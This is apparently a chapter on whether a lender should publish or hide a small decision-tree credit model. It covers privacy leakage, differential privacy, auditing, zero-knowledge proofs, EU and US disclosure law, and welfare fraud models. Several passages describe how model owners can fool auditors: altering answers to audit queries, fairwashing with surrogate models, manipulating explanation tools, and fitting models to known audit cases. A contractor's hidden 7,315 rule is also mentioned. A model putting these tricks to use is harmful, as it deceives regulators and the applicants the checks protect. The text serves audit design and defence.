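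The smallest single tree leaked less about its training data than the largest, as the theorem suggests. But as the researchers added trees, a collection of the smallest eventually leaked more than a collection of the largest, perhaps because small trees differ more in structure. A lender therefore can't assume that several trees are safe to release together just because each would be safe to release alone.

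Hsu and colleagues propose two limits on how many trees to release. The lender stops adding trees before the reconstruction error falls more than 35% below a baseline, or earlier if extra trees no longer add much robustness. These limits gave two trees for COMPAS, four for the FICO credit data and 12 for a diabetes dataset. The 35% is only an illustration, and a stricter lender would release fewer trees.

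A hundred records is far fewer than most lenders have, and the researchers kept to a few hundred trees because DRAFT can't handle many more. The amount of information small trees can carry grows very slowly with the number of borrowers. With 50 answers and an outcome each, 100 borrowers' records fill 5,100 bits, and 200 four-leaf trees with counts could carry up to about 16,000. For 1,000 borrowers, the records fill 51,000 bits, and the same number of trees could carry at most about 21,000. That isn't enough to rebuild records that have no pattern, though real records do have patterns and need fewer bits. A lender with many borrowers and very small trees is probably at much less risk of full reconstruction than the experiments suggest, but the size of the dataset doesn't protect a borrower who is alone in her leaf.

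### Adding noise for a guarantee

Differential privacy protects every individual, including that borrower. It requires the training algorithm to use randomness, so that no single record has much effect on the result. Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, give the definition for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and any set of results U:

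P(result from D₁ is in U) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D₂ is in U)

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives more privacy. With ε = 1, training is at most 2.7 times as likely to produce any particular tree with a borrower's record as without it. With ε = 30, which some experiments use, the factor is about ten trillion, so there is almost no guarantee of privacy. Even with a small budget, an attacker can learn that people with high debts and new jobs often default and apply this to a borrower he knows, whether or not her record was in the data.

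If the tree's questions are fixed in advance, the lender can meet the definition by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε to each count. In the larger example with 1,000 borrowers, the third leaf has 24 who repaid and 16 who defaulted. With ε = 1, the noise averages one borrower per count and has about a 0.1% chance of reversing the leaf's decision. With ε = 0.1, the noise averages ten borrowers per count and the chance rises to about 31%.

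Choosing the questions from the data also uses privacy budget. *FedGA-Tree* (2025) explains that earlier methods divide the budget by the depth of the tree, then by the number of possible splits. With ε = 1, three levels and 50 candidate questions, each question at each level gets 1/150 of the budget, so the noise added to each count averages 150 borrowers. *Differentially Private Selection using Smooth Sensitivity* (2025) describes a method from Friedman and Schuster that uses less budget. It compares all the features in one step and picks one at random, with better features more likely to be chosen. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that deeper trees use more of the budget, which gives small trees an advantage.

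Another way to save privacy budget is to choose the questions at random, without looking at the data, and use the whole budget for the counts. Gorgé and colleagues attacked forests built this way, with up to 30 trees trained on 100 records. They extended DRAFT to search for the dataset most likely to have produced the noisy counts. The noise made reconstruction less accurate, but the only forests that leaked none of their training data predicted no better than giving everyone the same answer.

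This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the effect of each record but doesn't rule out all reconstruction. A lender with more data may also lose less accuracy, since the same noise matters less in a leaf with 4,000 borrowers than in one with 40. However, Gorgé and colleagues report that training on more than 100 records did not improve their forests' predictions.

Privacy also makes a model harder to read. A forest of 30 trees with random questions doesn't give an applicant a useful reason for a decision. A single private tree can be as short as the loan tree, but the noise added for privacy may have determined some of its questions, and a leaf that no borrower reached can show a positive count.

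Switching between trees means adding more noise to each one, because the privacy budgets of all trees trained on the same borrowers add up. If the lender wants a total budget of 1 and expects to release ten trees, each tree can have a budget of only 0.1. Even with the questions fixed in advance, a leaf with 24 repaid loans and 16 defaults would then give the wrong decision in about three of the ten trees.

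## Auditing a model with and without publishing it

A lender that hides its tree, whether to slow down fraudsters or to protect past borrowers, may still have to show a regulator that it decides properly. An audit can answer three questions, and each needs different evidence:

- **Is the rule acceptable?** The auditor needs the tree itself to find out what it does for every possible applicant.
- **Does the lender really use it?** She needs the code and logs from the lender's computers, or decisions that real applicants received.
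- **Did it make this particular decision?** She needs the figures that the lender recorded for the applicant, and some assurance that nobody has changed the tree since.

### Whether people read small models well

A program can check any property the auditor specifies, but a person has to notice when a rule makes no sense. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's internals helps people catch its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

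The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some had a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area), some had one with eight, and a comparison group had no model. About half of those with a model saw its weights, while the others saw only its predictions. The two models made the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from the way the researchers presented the model. After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate.

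The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and did not account for this unusual combination, so its price was far too high. People who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing their model's predictions. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed the model no more closely than people given an eight-feature model with hidden weights, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. A repeat with 750 people and prices ten times lower gave much the same results.

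In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and those who then saw the weights did no worse on the unusual apartments than those who didn't. In the fourth, with 800 people, those who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model's mistakes, unless a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distract people from the case in front of them.

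These participants were laypeople using a linear model, so the results may not apply to experts or to trees. They also judged one case after another, as a loan officer does, whereas an auditor can search for cases that the model would get wrong. The researchers did this when they used the large bathroom weight to design the odd apartments. A lender could reduce the problem by having its officers assess each application before they see the tree's decision.

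A model's size also affects how easily people can follow it. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of models considered readable, and how those outputs would change if the input changed slightly. Participants became less accurate as the number of operations rose. The loan tree needs at most three comparisons to reach a decision.

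### Conditions that make no difference

Even a correct reading of a tree can give a misleading reason. Suppose an officer explains an approval by reading out the path to the third leaf: at most one missed payment, debt above 40% of income, and at least 24 months in the job. Anyone who meets the first and third conditions gets the loan, whatever their debt, but the explanation sounds as if the lender rewards debt.

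*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) calls such a condition redundant. To find redundant conditions, a program compares the path with every path that leads to a different decision and records the features on which they conflict. The approval path conflicts with the first refusal path only on missed payments, and with the final refusal path only on time in the job. The explanation must keep at least one conflicting feature for each opposing path, so it needs missed payments and time in the job but not debt.

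The path to the final refusal also has a redundant condition, "at most one missed payment". An applicant with debts above 40% and less than 24 months in the job is refused however many payments she has missed. Two of the loan tree's four paths are therefore longer than necessary.

Izza and colleagues tested trees from two learning programs on dozens of datasets. On average, 32% of the paths from one program and 47% from the other had redundant conditions. Optimal sparse trees also had redundant conditions, for example in five of the nine paths of the GOSDT tree for Monk 2 described earlier. In an optimal tree for noughts and crosses, one path listed five conditions when two were enough.

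A better learning algorithm can't always keep irrelevant conditions out of a tree's decision paths. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has at least one of ten warning signs. A correct tree has to test for the signs one at a time. If an applicant has only the last sign, her path to refusal includes tests for nine signs she doesn't have, although the tenth is the only reason she was refused.

Izza and colleagues argue that trees should not count as interpretable if this means that their paths give short explanations. But the paths can be shortened quickly. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) had already given a way to detect a redundant path in time proportional to the size of the tree, and removing the redundant conditions took well under a second per tree on average. Nothing more can be dropped from the resulting explanation, but it may not be the shortest possible one, which is much harder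 to find. Shorter explanations also reveal less about the model, since the trimmed approval letter no longer includes the 40% threshold.

### Misleading an auditor who can only submit queries

Suppose an auditor can't see the tree and instead submits 200 test applications, half from men and half from women. The lender's real model would approve 60 of the men and 40 of the women, and the auditor accepts a gap of up to 10 percentage points. The lender can pass by approving ten more of the women in the test, while still using its real model for actual applicants.

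According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), a dishonest owner who doesn't know what the auditor expects does best to start from the real model's answers and change only as many as needed to pass the fairness test. An auditor with her own data on similar applicants can judge which answers a plausible model would give. The owner can't be sure how much deviation she will accept, but a small manipulation may still pass.

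Fairwashing means making an unfair system look fair. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that no auditor can detect it from the audit answers alone, and proposes comparing them with a second source. If that source reliably records the real model's decisions, a single mismatch proves manipulation. The auditor also has to judge the source's quality herself, because if she relies on the owner's account of it, the owner can again escape detection.

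For a lender, the second source could be letters from real applicants. If the audited rule differs from the real one on 1% of decisions, 300 randomly chosen letters will include at least one mismatch about 95% of the time.

An owner can also explain a model with a substitute that makes it look better than it is. Suppose the lender uses an opaque model that penalises applicants from certain postcodes, and presents the four-leaf tree as a summary that agrees with it on 95% of applications. The other 5% may be the people it refused because of their postcode. If the Rashomon set is large, the lender can choose a tree that contains nothing objectionable.

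*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) shows how to retrain a neural network slightly so that standard explanation tools produce different explanations while the network's accuracy hardly changes. A developer could use this to hide a bias from a regulator.

White-box access prevents these tricks for the model the auditor sees. She can prove how a tree treats every applicant and search it for a backdoor. But she still has to verify that the lender uses this tree, and outsiders have to trust her report.

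### Proving facts about a hidden tree

A zero-knowledge proof can reduce the need for that trust. Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, defines it as a protocol that convinces somebody that a statement is true while disclosing nothing else. Zhang and three co-authors published a version for decision trees in 2020. A lender would use it in three steps:

1. **Commit to the tree.** The lender publishes a short code computed from the tree and a long random number. Nobody can work out the tree from the code, and the lender can't find another tree that fits it.
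2. **Prove a property.** The auditor supplies test cases, and the lender proves how many of them the committed tree gets right.
3. **Prove each decision.** The lender attaches to every letter a proof that the committed tree gives this decision for this applicant's figures.

The random number is essential for a small tree. The 50 yes/no questions considered earlier allow at most 80 million four-leaf trees, so without the random number an attacker could compute the code for each tree and see which one matched.

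To make decisions easy to prove, the lender can build the code from the bottom of the tree up. The code for each question combines the question with the codes of the two branches below it, and the code at the top becomes the commitment. For an applicant with debts of 43% and 10 months in her job, the lender proves that it knows a chain of questions leading from the published code to a leaf marked "refuse", and that her figures lead along that chain at each step. The proof does not reveal the questions or the thresholds to her.

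Many proofs of this kind rely on the sumcheck protocol, which lets an auditor check a long sum without adding it up. Say there are four test cases, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the tree gets only the last one wrong. The product x₁x₂ of a case's two digits is 1 for that case and 0 for the others, so its sum over the four cases is the number of errors, which the lender claims is 1.

1. The lender replaces x₁ with z, adds up the formula over both values of x₂, and sends the result, z. The auditor checks that its values at z = 0 and z = 1 add up to 1. She then picks a random number, say 5, at which the value is 5.
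2. The lender sets x₁ to 5 and sends 5z. The auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, and picks another random number, say 7, at which the value is 35.
3. The lender uses its commitment to prove that the original formula really equals 35 at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 7.

If the lender claimed to have made no errors, it would have to send a different straight line in step 1. Two different lines meet at most once, so the lie almost certainly gives a wrong value at the auditor's random number. The lender then has to keep lying, and in step 3 the lie contradicts the commitment. A million test cases need only 20 rounds. Pappas and Papadopoulos, in *Sparrow*, give the chance that a false claim survives as at most

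d × n / |F|

where n is the number of rounds, d is the highest power in the formula (here 1), and |F| is how many numbers the auditor can choose from. With 20 rounds and a billion billion numbers, it is 20 in a billion billion. The lines themselves reveal a little about the errors, so a zero-knowledge version hides them behind random formulas.

These proofs are practical for trees. *Paper Review* (2023) reports that, with Zhang's method, a proof of accuracy on data with 54 features was 287 kilobytes and took 15.6 seconds to verify. In *Confidential-PROFITT*, Shamsabadi et al. (2023) prove that the training method was fair, so the result doesn't depend on the auditor's choice of test cases. A company could certify a tree in under two minutes on each of four datasets, including COMPAS and credit-card defaults. The method covers two definitions of fairness: demographic parity, which requires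 similar approval rates across groups, and equalised odds, which requires similar rates of correct and mistaken approvals.

Pappas and Papadopoulos's method lets a lender prove that it trained a tree correctly on a committed dataset. The program checks the finished tree, which is faster than training it again. For about four million records with 16 features, producing the proof used 950 megabytes of memory, only 1.4 times as much as running the check without a proof. An older type of proof needed 90 gigabytes for a quarter as many records. *ZKBoost* (2026) extends proofs of training to XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* presents fairness proofs that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the owner.

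### When a valid proof misleads

A proof of accuracy covers only the cases in the audit. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show that an owner who knows those cases before committing to a model can prepare one that does well on them and badly on everything else. One such model could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy but be right on less than 30% of new cases from the same population. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not detect the manipulation. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable, including Zhang's if the auditor uses a public dataset.

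The remedy is for the lender to commit first and for the auditor to draw random cases afterwards. Suppose the lender promises an error of at most t, and the auditor accepts if the error on n cases is at most t + δ. If she accepts, she can be confident that the true error is at most t + 2δ. The chance that a model with a higher error passes is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

With t = 12%, δ = 2% and 10,000 cases, the auditor accepts a measured error of up to 14% and can rule out a true error above 16%, with less than a 0.1% chance of being wrong. To halve the margin δ, she needs four times as many cases. She also needs new cases for every audit, because the lender has seen the old ones. Collecting new loan cases is slow, since it takes months or years to learn who repaid.

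This kind of cheating is much harder with small trees. With 40,000 random cases and δ = 2%, the chance that any four-leaf tree with a true error above 16% would pass is below one in 100,000. This bound comes from applying the same formula to each of the 80 million possible four-leaf trees. It holds even if the lender sees the cases first, but the lender must also prove that its tree has only four leaves and uses only the 50 agreed questions.

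*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* gives a way to prove that a model is fair to the people whose data it receives in use, without relying on a fixed set of test cases. Proofs of training have a different weakness. The lender chooses the training data, so it can follow the training procedure exactly on misleading records and still produce a valid proof.

The contractor's rule about loans of exactly 7,315 would hardly affect accuracy or fairness, so a committed tree containing it would pass an audit of those properties. Luck and colleagues point out that zero-knowledge proofs can establish many other properties. The lender could also prove that no approval depends on the exact amount, but the auditor would have to think to ask for that proof.

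### What each kind of audit lets outsiders check

| Kind of audit | Is the rule acceptable? | Did it make this decision? | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The auditor sees only a sample of answers, which the lender may have altered | Nobody can tell without records of real decisions | Whatever the answers reveal, if he can see them |
| Confidential inspection | The auditor can check everything, and outsiders have to trust her | The auditor can compare the tree with logs and letters | Nothing new, unless the auditor leaks the tree |
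| Zero-knowledge proof | Anyone who can verify the proof can check the proved properties | Each applicant can check her own proof | The proved facts, and whatever the decisions reveal |
| Publication | Anyone can check everything | Each applicant can work out her own decision | The whole tree |

A zero-knowledge proof does little to keep the loan tree secret, because seven well-chosen decisions with exact explanations are enough to copy it. It protects a large forest better, because copying one usually takes many more queries. The proof also limits what the auditor learns. She receives only the number of errors, whereas the answers to 10,000 ordinary queries would let her reconstruct much of the tree.

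The lender can also combine the methods. It shows the tree to an auditor in confidence, the auditor reads it and signs the commitment, and each applicant then receives a proof that the signed tree decided their application. The auditor can spot the rule about 7,315, and the applicants can tell if the lender later switches trees. The applicants still have to rely on the auditor's judgement that the rule is acceptable, but they could judge the rule themselves if the lender published the tree.

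## How high-stakes institutions decide what to disclose

The law limits a lender's choice between these audits by giving refused applicants and regulators some rights to information. Courts have had to decide how far those rights go. Much of the public debate about disclosure concerns welfare agencies, which use similar models to choose whose benefits to investigate.

### Publish, show to auditors, or keep secret

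People who want full publication argue that a rule that decides who gets a loan or keeps their benefits works much like a law, and that people should be able to read the laws that apply to them. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, makes part of this case in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that someone refused by an obscure algorithm can't tell whether the decision was fair and so can't challenge it. BEUC asks for explanations of individual decisions, but a small model is easy to publish in full, and an applicant who can read the whole loan tree can also see how it treats everyone else.

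The manipulation of Colombia's poverty score is probably the best evidence against publishing a classifier. Publication is also hard to reverse, because people will still know which features count after a lender changes a threshold they have learned to beat.

Others would show the rule only to auditors and courts. They agree that someone independent must check it, but see no reason for that to be the applicant, who has an interest in gaming it. An auditor can examine every leaf and must keep what she learns confidential, but she knows nothing about the individual applicants. Suppose the credit bureau has put a stranger's missed payments in an applicant's file. The auditor would find nothing wrong with the tree, while the applicant would spot the mistake if she knew that missed payments counted and could see her own record.

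The Dutch government defended full secrecy in a case about SyRI, a system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. It argued that citizens could adjust their conduct if they knew the risk indicators. This argument is most plausible for models that select people for investigation, because offenders who know the indicators can avoid showing them, while an honest person who is selected can still clear her name. However, an investigation can be frightening and may delay payments a family needs. Secrecy also stops outsiders from testing the government's argument, because they can't tell whether the indicators are things people could change.

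### Two different reasons for secrecy

Owners often mention security and trade secrets together, although security concerns applicants and trade secrets concern competitors. EU law protects information as a trade secret only if people in the trade don't generally know it or have ready access to it. The information must also have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The loan tree's 40% threshold may not qualify for long if refusal letters reveal it to anyone who asks for a loan.

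The two reasons for hiding a model, protecting a trade secret and preventing gaming, also last for different lengths of time. A retired model may still be valuable to a competitor, but the security reason for hiding it ends when the owner stops using it, unless its replacement is very similar. A welfare agency has no competitors for its claimants, so any trade secret in its model usually belongs to a supplier. The agency can refuse to buy a model if the supplier insists on keeping it secret.

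An owner who cites security as a reason to withhold a rule should be able to explain which feature people would alter, how they would do it, and how much money or effort it would take. The lender can do this for debt but not for missed payments, so security is a poor reason to hide the rule about missed payments.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) is the main European ruling on trade secrets in credit scoring. A phone operator refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what the agency had to tell her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The agency had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested,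 contrary to that rating, that her credit standing was very good.

An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought that a woman scored by an agency should receive the data about her that the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. In a scoring system or tree, the ends of those intervals are the thresholds. To let her check this information, the expert would also have required the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

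The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a woman has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that an agency actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency doesn't have to disclose the full algorithm, but it can't refuse to explain on the ground that its model is complicated. The judges added that it may be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

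That is a counterfactual explanation. The applicant with debts at 45% of income and 18 months in her job would learn that she would have got the loan with debts at 40% or with 24 months in the job. The lender could also send her the tree. The objection to complex formulas hardly applies to four lines of plain text, so the tree would probably count as an explanation, though the ruling does not oblige the lender to provide all of it.

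If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the judges held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

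The ruling doesn't settle what happens when the owner fears that people will game the classifier. The GDPR lets governments restrict the right of access by law, for example to protect the rights of others, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and preserves the essence of the right. A lender can't impose such a restriction itself. The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender whose staff genuinely reconsider each case may fall outside it.

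### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, these include credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages, and systems that public authorities use to decide on benefits. Most of the duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

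| Duty for credit and benefit systems | Who receives the information or protection | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 13) | The organisation that uses the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Mainly users of the system and people affected by it | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of decisions (Article 86) | The person affected | Formally 2 August 2026, but probably of little use before 2 December 2027 |

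The last date is uncertain because the omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk but not Article 86, whose right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems. A refused applicant who invoked that right in December 2026 would therefore have a weak case, though she could still rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated. The deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028.

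If a lender starts using the loan tree before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. This may discourage private lenders from replacing an old tree, even when fraudsters have learned to beat it, because a new tree with different questions could count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

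The European Commission's text of *Article 13* covers what a system's provider must tell the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. A contractor that built the loan tree would have to give the lender instructions stating the tree's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, and any foreseeable circumstances that could make it less reliable. The instructions would also have to help the lender's staff interpret the tree's decisions. The lender would learn, for example, that applicants can hide debt, but Article 13 wouldn't require anyone to tell the applicants.

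Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. A false employment record is arguably an input designed to make the model err, unlike a real change such as paying off a debt. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article does not oblige an owner to hide its model, and for a tree that outsiders can copy in a few queries, checking the applicant's figures is a more convincing measure than secrecy. The omnibus lets products that also fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with that act.

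Article 86 gives an affected person the right to ask the deployer what part the AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* covers decisions that someone takes on the basis of a system's output, so it should also apply when a loan officer approves or refuses a loan after reading the tree's output. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, and other laws may create exceptions. The Act also supports disclosure to auditors. Under the omnibus, bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the national market surveillance authority when they need it for their work.

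### Credit refusals in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, have required American lenders to explain refusals. A lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A lender can't meet this requirement just by telling her that she failed to reach the required score.

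Regulation B's sample form lists delinquent credit obligations, excessive obligations in relation to income, and length of employment among its possible reasons. These almost exactly match the loan tree's three features. The official commentary says that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

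The American notice lists features, whereas the kind of explanation the European judges suggested also shows how much they would have to change to alter the decision. The applicant with debts at 45% and 18 months in her job could receive a letter that says "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "length of employment". She would know what to check for mistakes, but not whether to repay 2,000 or 10,000. Someone planning to hide debts wouldn't know how much to hide either, but could find out by applying a few more times.

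### Four welfare models

Governments have used models to choose which benefit recipients to investigate, and four of these became public in very different ways.

| System | Type of model | What outsiders saw | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Netherlands | Not disclosed | Neither the risk model nor its indicators | The law behind it violated the right to private life |
| Rotterdam | 500 boosted trees using 315 features | The model and its training data | Higher risk scores for women, parents and people with poor Dutch |
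| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Additive model with 15 features | The model and results from tests and a pilot | Bias that changed direction, and no improvement on caseworkers |
| Family benefits, France | Logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability | The code of retired versions | Higher risk scores for people who were poor or unemployed |

SyRI combined records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the legislation was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify its intrusion into people's private lives. The government had withheld the risk model from the judges as well as the public, so the court couldn't check the government's account of how the system worked. The government might have done better if it had let the judges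 or an independent expert examine the model, so the judgment is stronger evidence against total secrecy than for full publication.

Rotterdam's model ranked about 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud. The city stopped using it in 2021, the same year its audit office warned about possible bias. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, later obtained the model and its training data. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), by Lighthouse and the magazine *WIRED*, describes how they changed the details of imaginary recipients to see how the scores changed. The journalists needed the working model because it contained 500 decision trees, too many to follow by eye, and a published list of features would have told them much less.

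Amsterdam's Smart Check was an additive model, so staff could see how much each feature contributed. It left out gender and nationality, but *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025 that an early version still wrongly flagged migrants more often than others. The city adjusted the training data to correct this. In a live pilot in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged more Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city dropped it. The readable model made the system easier to inspect, but the city found these faults by measuring results on groups of real applicants.

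The French family-benefits agency, CNAF, scores millions of households to find likely overpayments. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the source code of versions that the agency no longer used and published an analysis in 2023. In those versions, low income, unemployment and living on minimum benefits all raised the score. The agency had refused to release the version then in use, saying that fraudsters could exploit it. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

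Releasing retired versions is a sensible compromise if the current model is really different. But the French features suggest that the agency exaggerated the risk. A claimant who earned more to lower her score would lose some of her benefits, and if she falsely reported a higher income, she would lose them without having the extra money. Such features are unfair to poor people partly because they are hard to change.

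None of the four investigations reported evidence that claimants had gamed the model. That doesn't prove they couldn't, because the systems were largely secret and claimants had little chance to learn the rules. Disclosure did produce evidence of bias and weak performance. A welfare agency that still fears gaming can select some cases for investigation at random. Offenders then can't avoid every check by learning the indicators, and the agency gets an unbiased sample for measuring its model's errors.

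### Malware and payment fraud

The case for secrecy is much stronger for software that detects malicious programs or stolen payment cards. Many attackers are organised groups that sell their methods to one another, so one person's discovery can quickly help thousands of others. Attackers can also try again within seconds. A malware author can test hundreds of versions of a program on his own copy of a detector, and a card thief can test stolen numbers with tiny purchases. A loan applicant can't do this, because each application takes time and may leave a record with a credit bureau.

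The people affected by these decisions also differ in how much explanation they need. A malware detector mostly classifies files, and a criminal has no claim to an explanation of how it detected his program. An honest developer whose program is blocked needs a way to appeal, but the security company can examine the program and correct the mistake without revealing its rules. Similarly, a bank can ask a customer to confirm a suspicious payment. A phone call can often fix a wrongful block, so the customer has less need to know the rule than someone refused a mortgage.

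EU law reflects some of this difference. According to *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the AI Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes fraud detection. The Act has no such exception for public benefits. For example, the European Commission considers a system high-risk if it flags benefit claims for a caseworker to check for fraud, because a flag can delay or stop a payment. The guidelines on this classification were still a draft when the firm described them. Even with the fraud exception, a bank that automatically closes a customer's account may owe them an explanation under the GDPR.

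Secrecy doesn't last in these fields either. Model owners learn of many mistakes quickly, so they can keep their advantage by updating their models often. Cardholders, for example, dispute charges they don't recognise, often within weeks. A lender, however, may wait a year or more to learn that a borrower has defaulted, so it can't rely on rapid updates and has to make its rule harder to game from the start.

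### What to release from the loan tree

The lender can make a separate decision about each feature, since applicants can fake some more easily than others.

| Feature | How an applicant could fake it | Protection that works with a published threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | Hardly at all, since a credit bureau keeps the record | Let applicants see and correct the record |
| Debt as a share of income | Move debt into a relative's name | Use the average over six months |
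| Months in the job | Submit a false employment record | Confirm claims with employers |

Publishing the names of the three features reveals little. Most applicants would guess them, and an American lender would have to name the relevant ones in its refusal letters anyway. The names help an honest applicant check the right records. The lender can also say whether a higher value of each feature helps or hurts an applicant, which is just as easy to guess for these three.

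The thresholds are more useful to everybody, including applicants who want to know how much debt to hide. But a European lender may have to mention them in explanations, and someone could learn all of them from three well-chosen refusal letters. If the lender tells each applicant the thresholds that affected her but keeps them off its website, it mainly disadvantages people who don't know anyone else who has applied. It would do better to assume that the thresholds will become known and publish them once its checks are in place.

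An applicant with high debts can see from a decision tree that a long time in her job will make up for them, so she can choose whether to reduce her debts or stay in the job, whichever is easier. The weights in a scoring system allow the same comparison. If the features are easy to fake, the system's owner could name the two or three that lose an applicant the most points and withhold the exact weights. This gives applicants some guidance and, until enough of them compare their scores, makes it harder to calculate the easiest way to cheat. A lender using a tree has little reason to publish the number of past borrowers in each leaf, because applicants don't need these counts and they can expose the borrowers.

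The lender can keep its checks secret more easily than its rule. Suppose a loan is worth 1,000 to an applicant, a false employment record costs 200, and the lender confirms a randomly chosen share q of job claims. If a cheat who is caught only loses the loan, she gains on average

1,000 × (1 − q) − 200

so the lender must check more than 80% of claims to make cheating unprofitable. If it also reports her to a fraud register, which costs her another 3,000 in lost credit, her average gain is

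1,000 × (1 − q) − 3,000 × q − 200 = 800 − 4,000q

and checking slightly more than 20% is enough. The lender can publish that percentage. The secret is which applications it will check, and it draws new ones at random every day, so a leak does no lasting harm. This meets Carlini and colleagues' definition of a legitimate secret far better than the 40% threshold does.

Whether publishing the tree helps the lender also depends on who responds. Among the 1,000 past borrowers, the final refusal leaf contained 34 who repaid and 66 who defaulted. Suppose 13 people like those 66, about a fifth, read the tree and get a loan by faking a feature. If a default costs the lender as much as turning away a good borrower, it breaks even when 13 of the 34 good borrowers also qualify, by paying off debts or waiting. If a default costs one and a half times as much, it needs 20. To break even, the lender therefore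 needs good borrowers to respond at two or three times the rate of bad ones, which is plausible only if its checks make cheating much harder than honest improvement.

A lender could test whether publishing its thresholds increases defaults by publishing them in half of its regions and comparing default rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 9%, it would need about 2,900 loans in each half, and it would have to wait long enough for defaults to occur. In the meantime, it can check whether borrowers who were just under the 40% debt limit return to their old level of debt soon after getting the loan.
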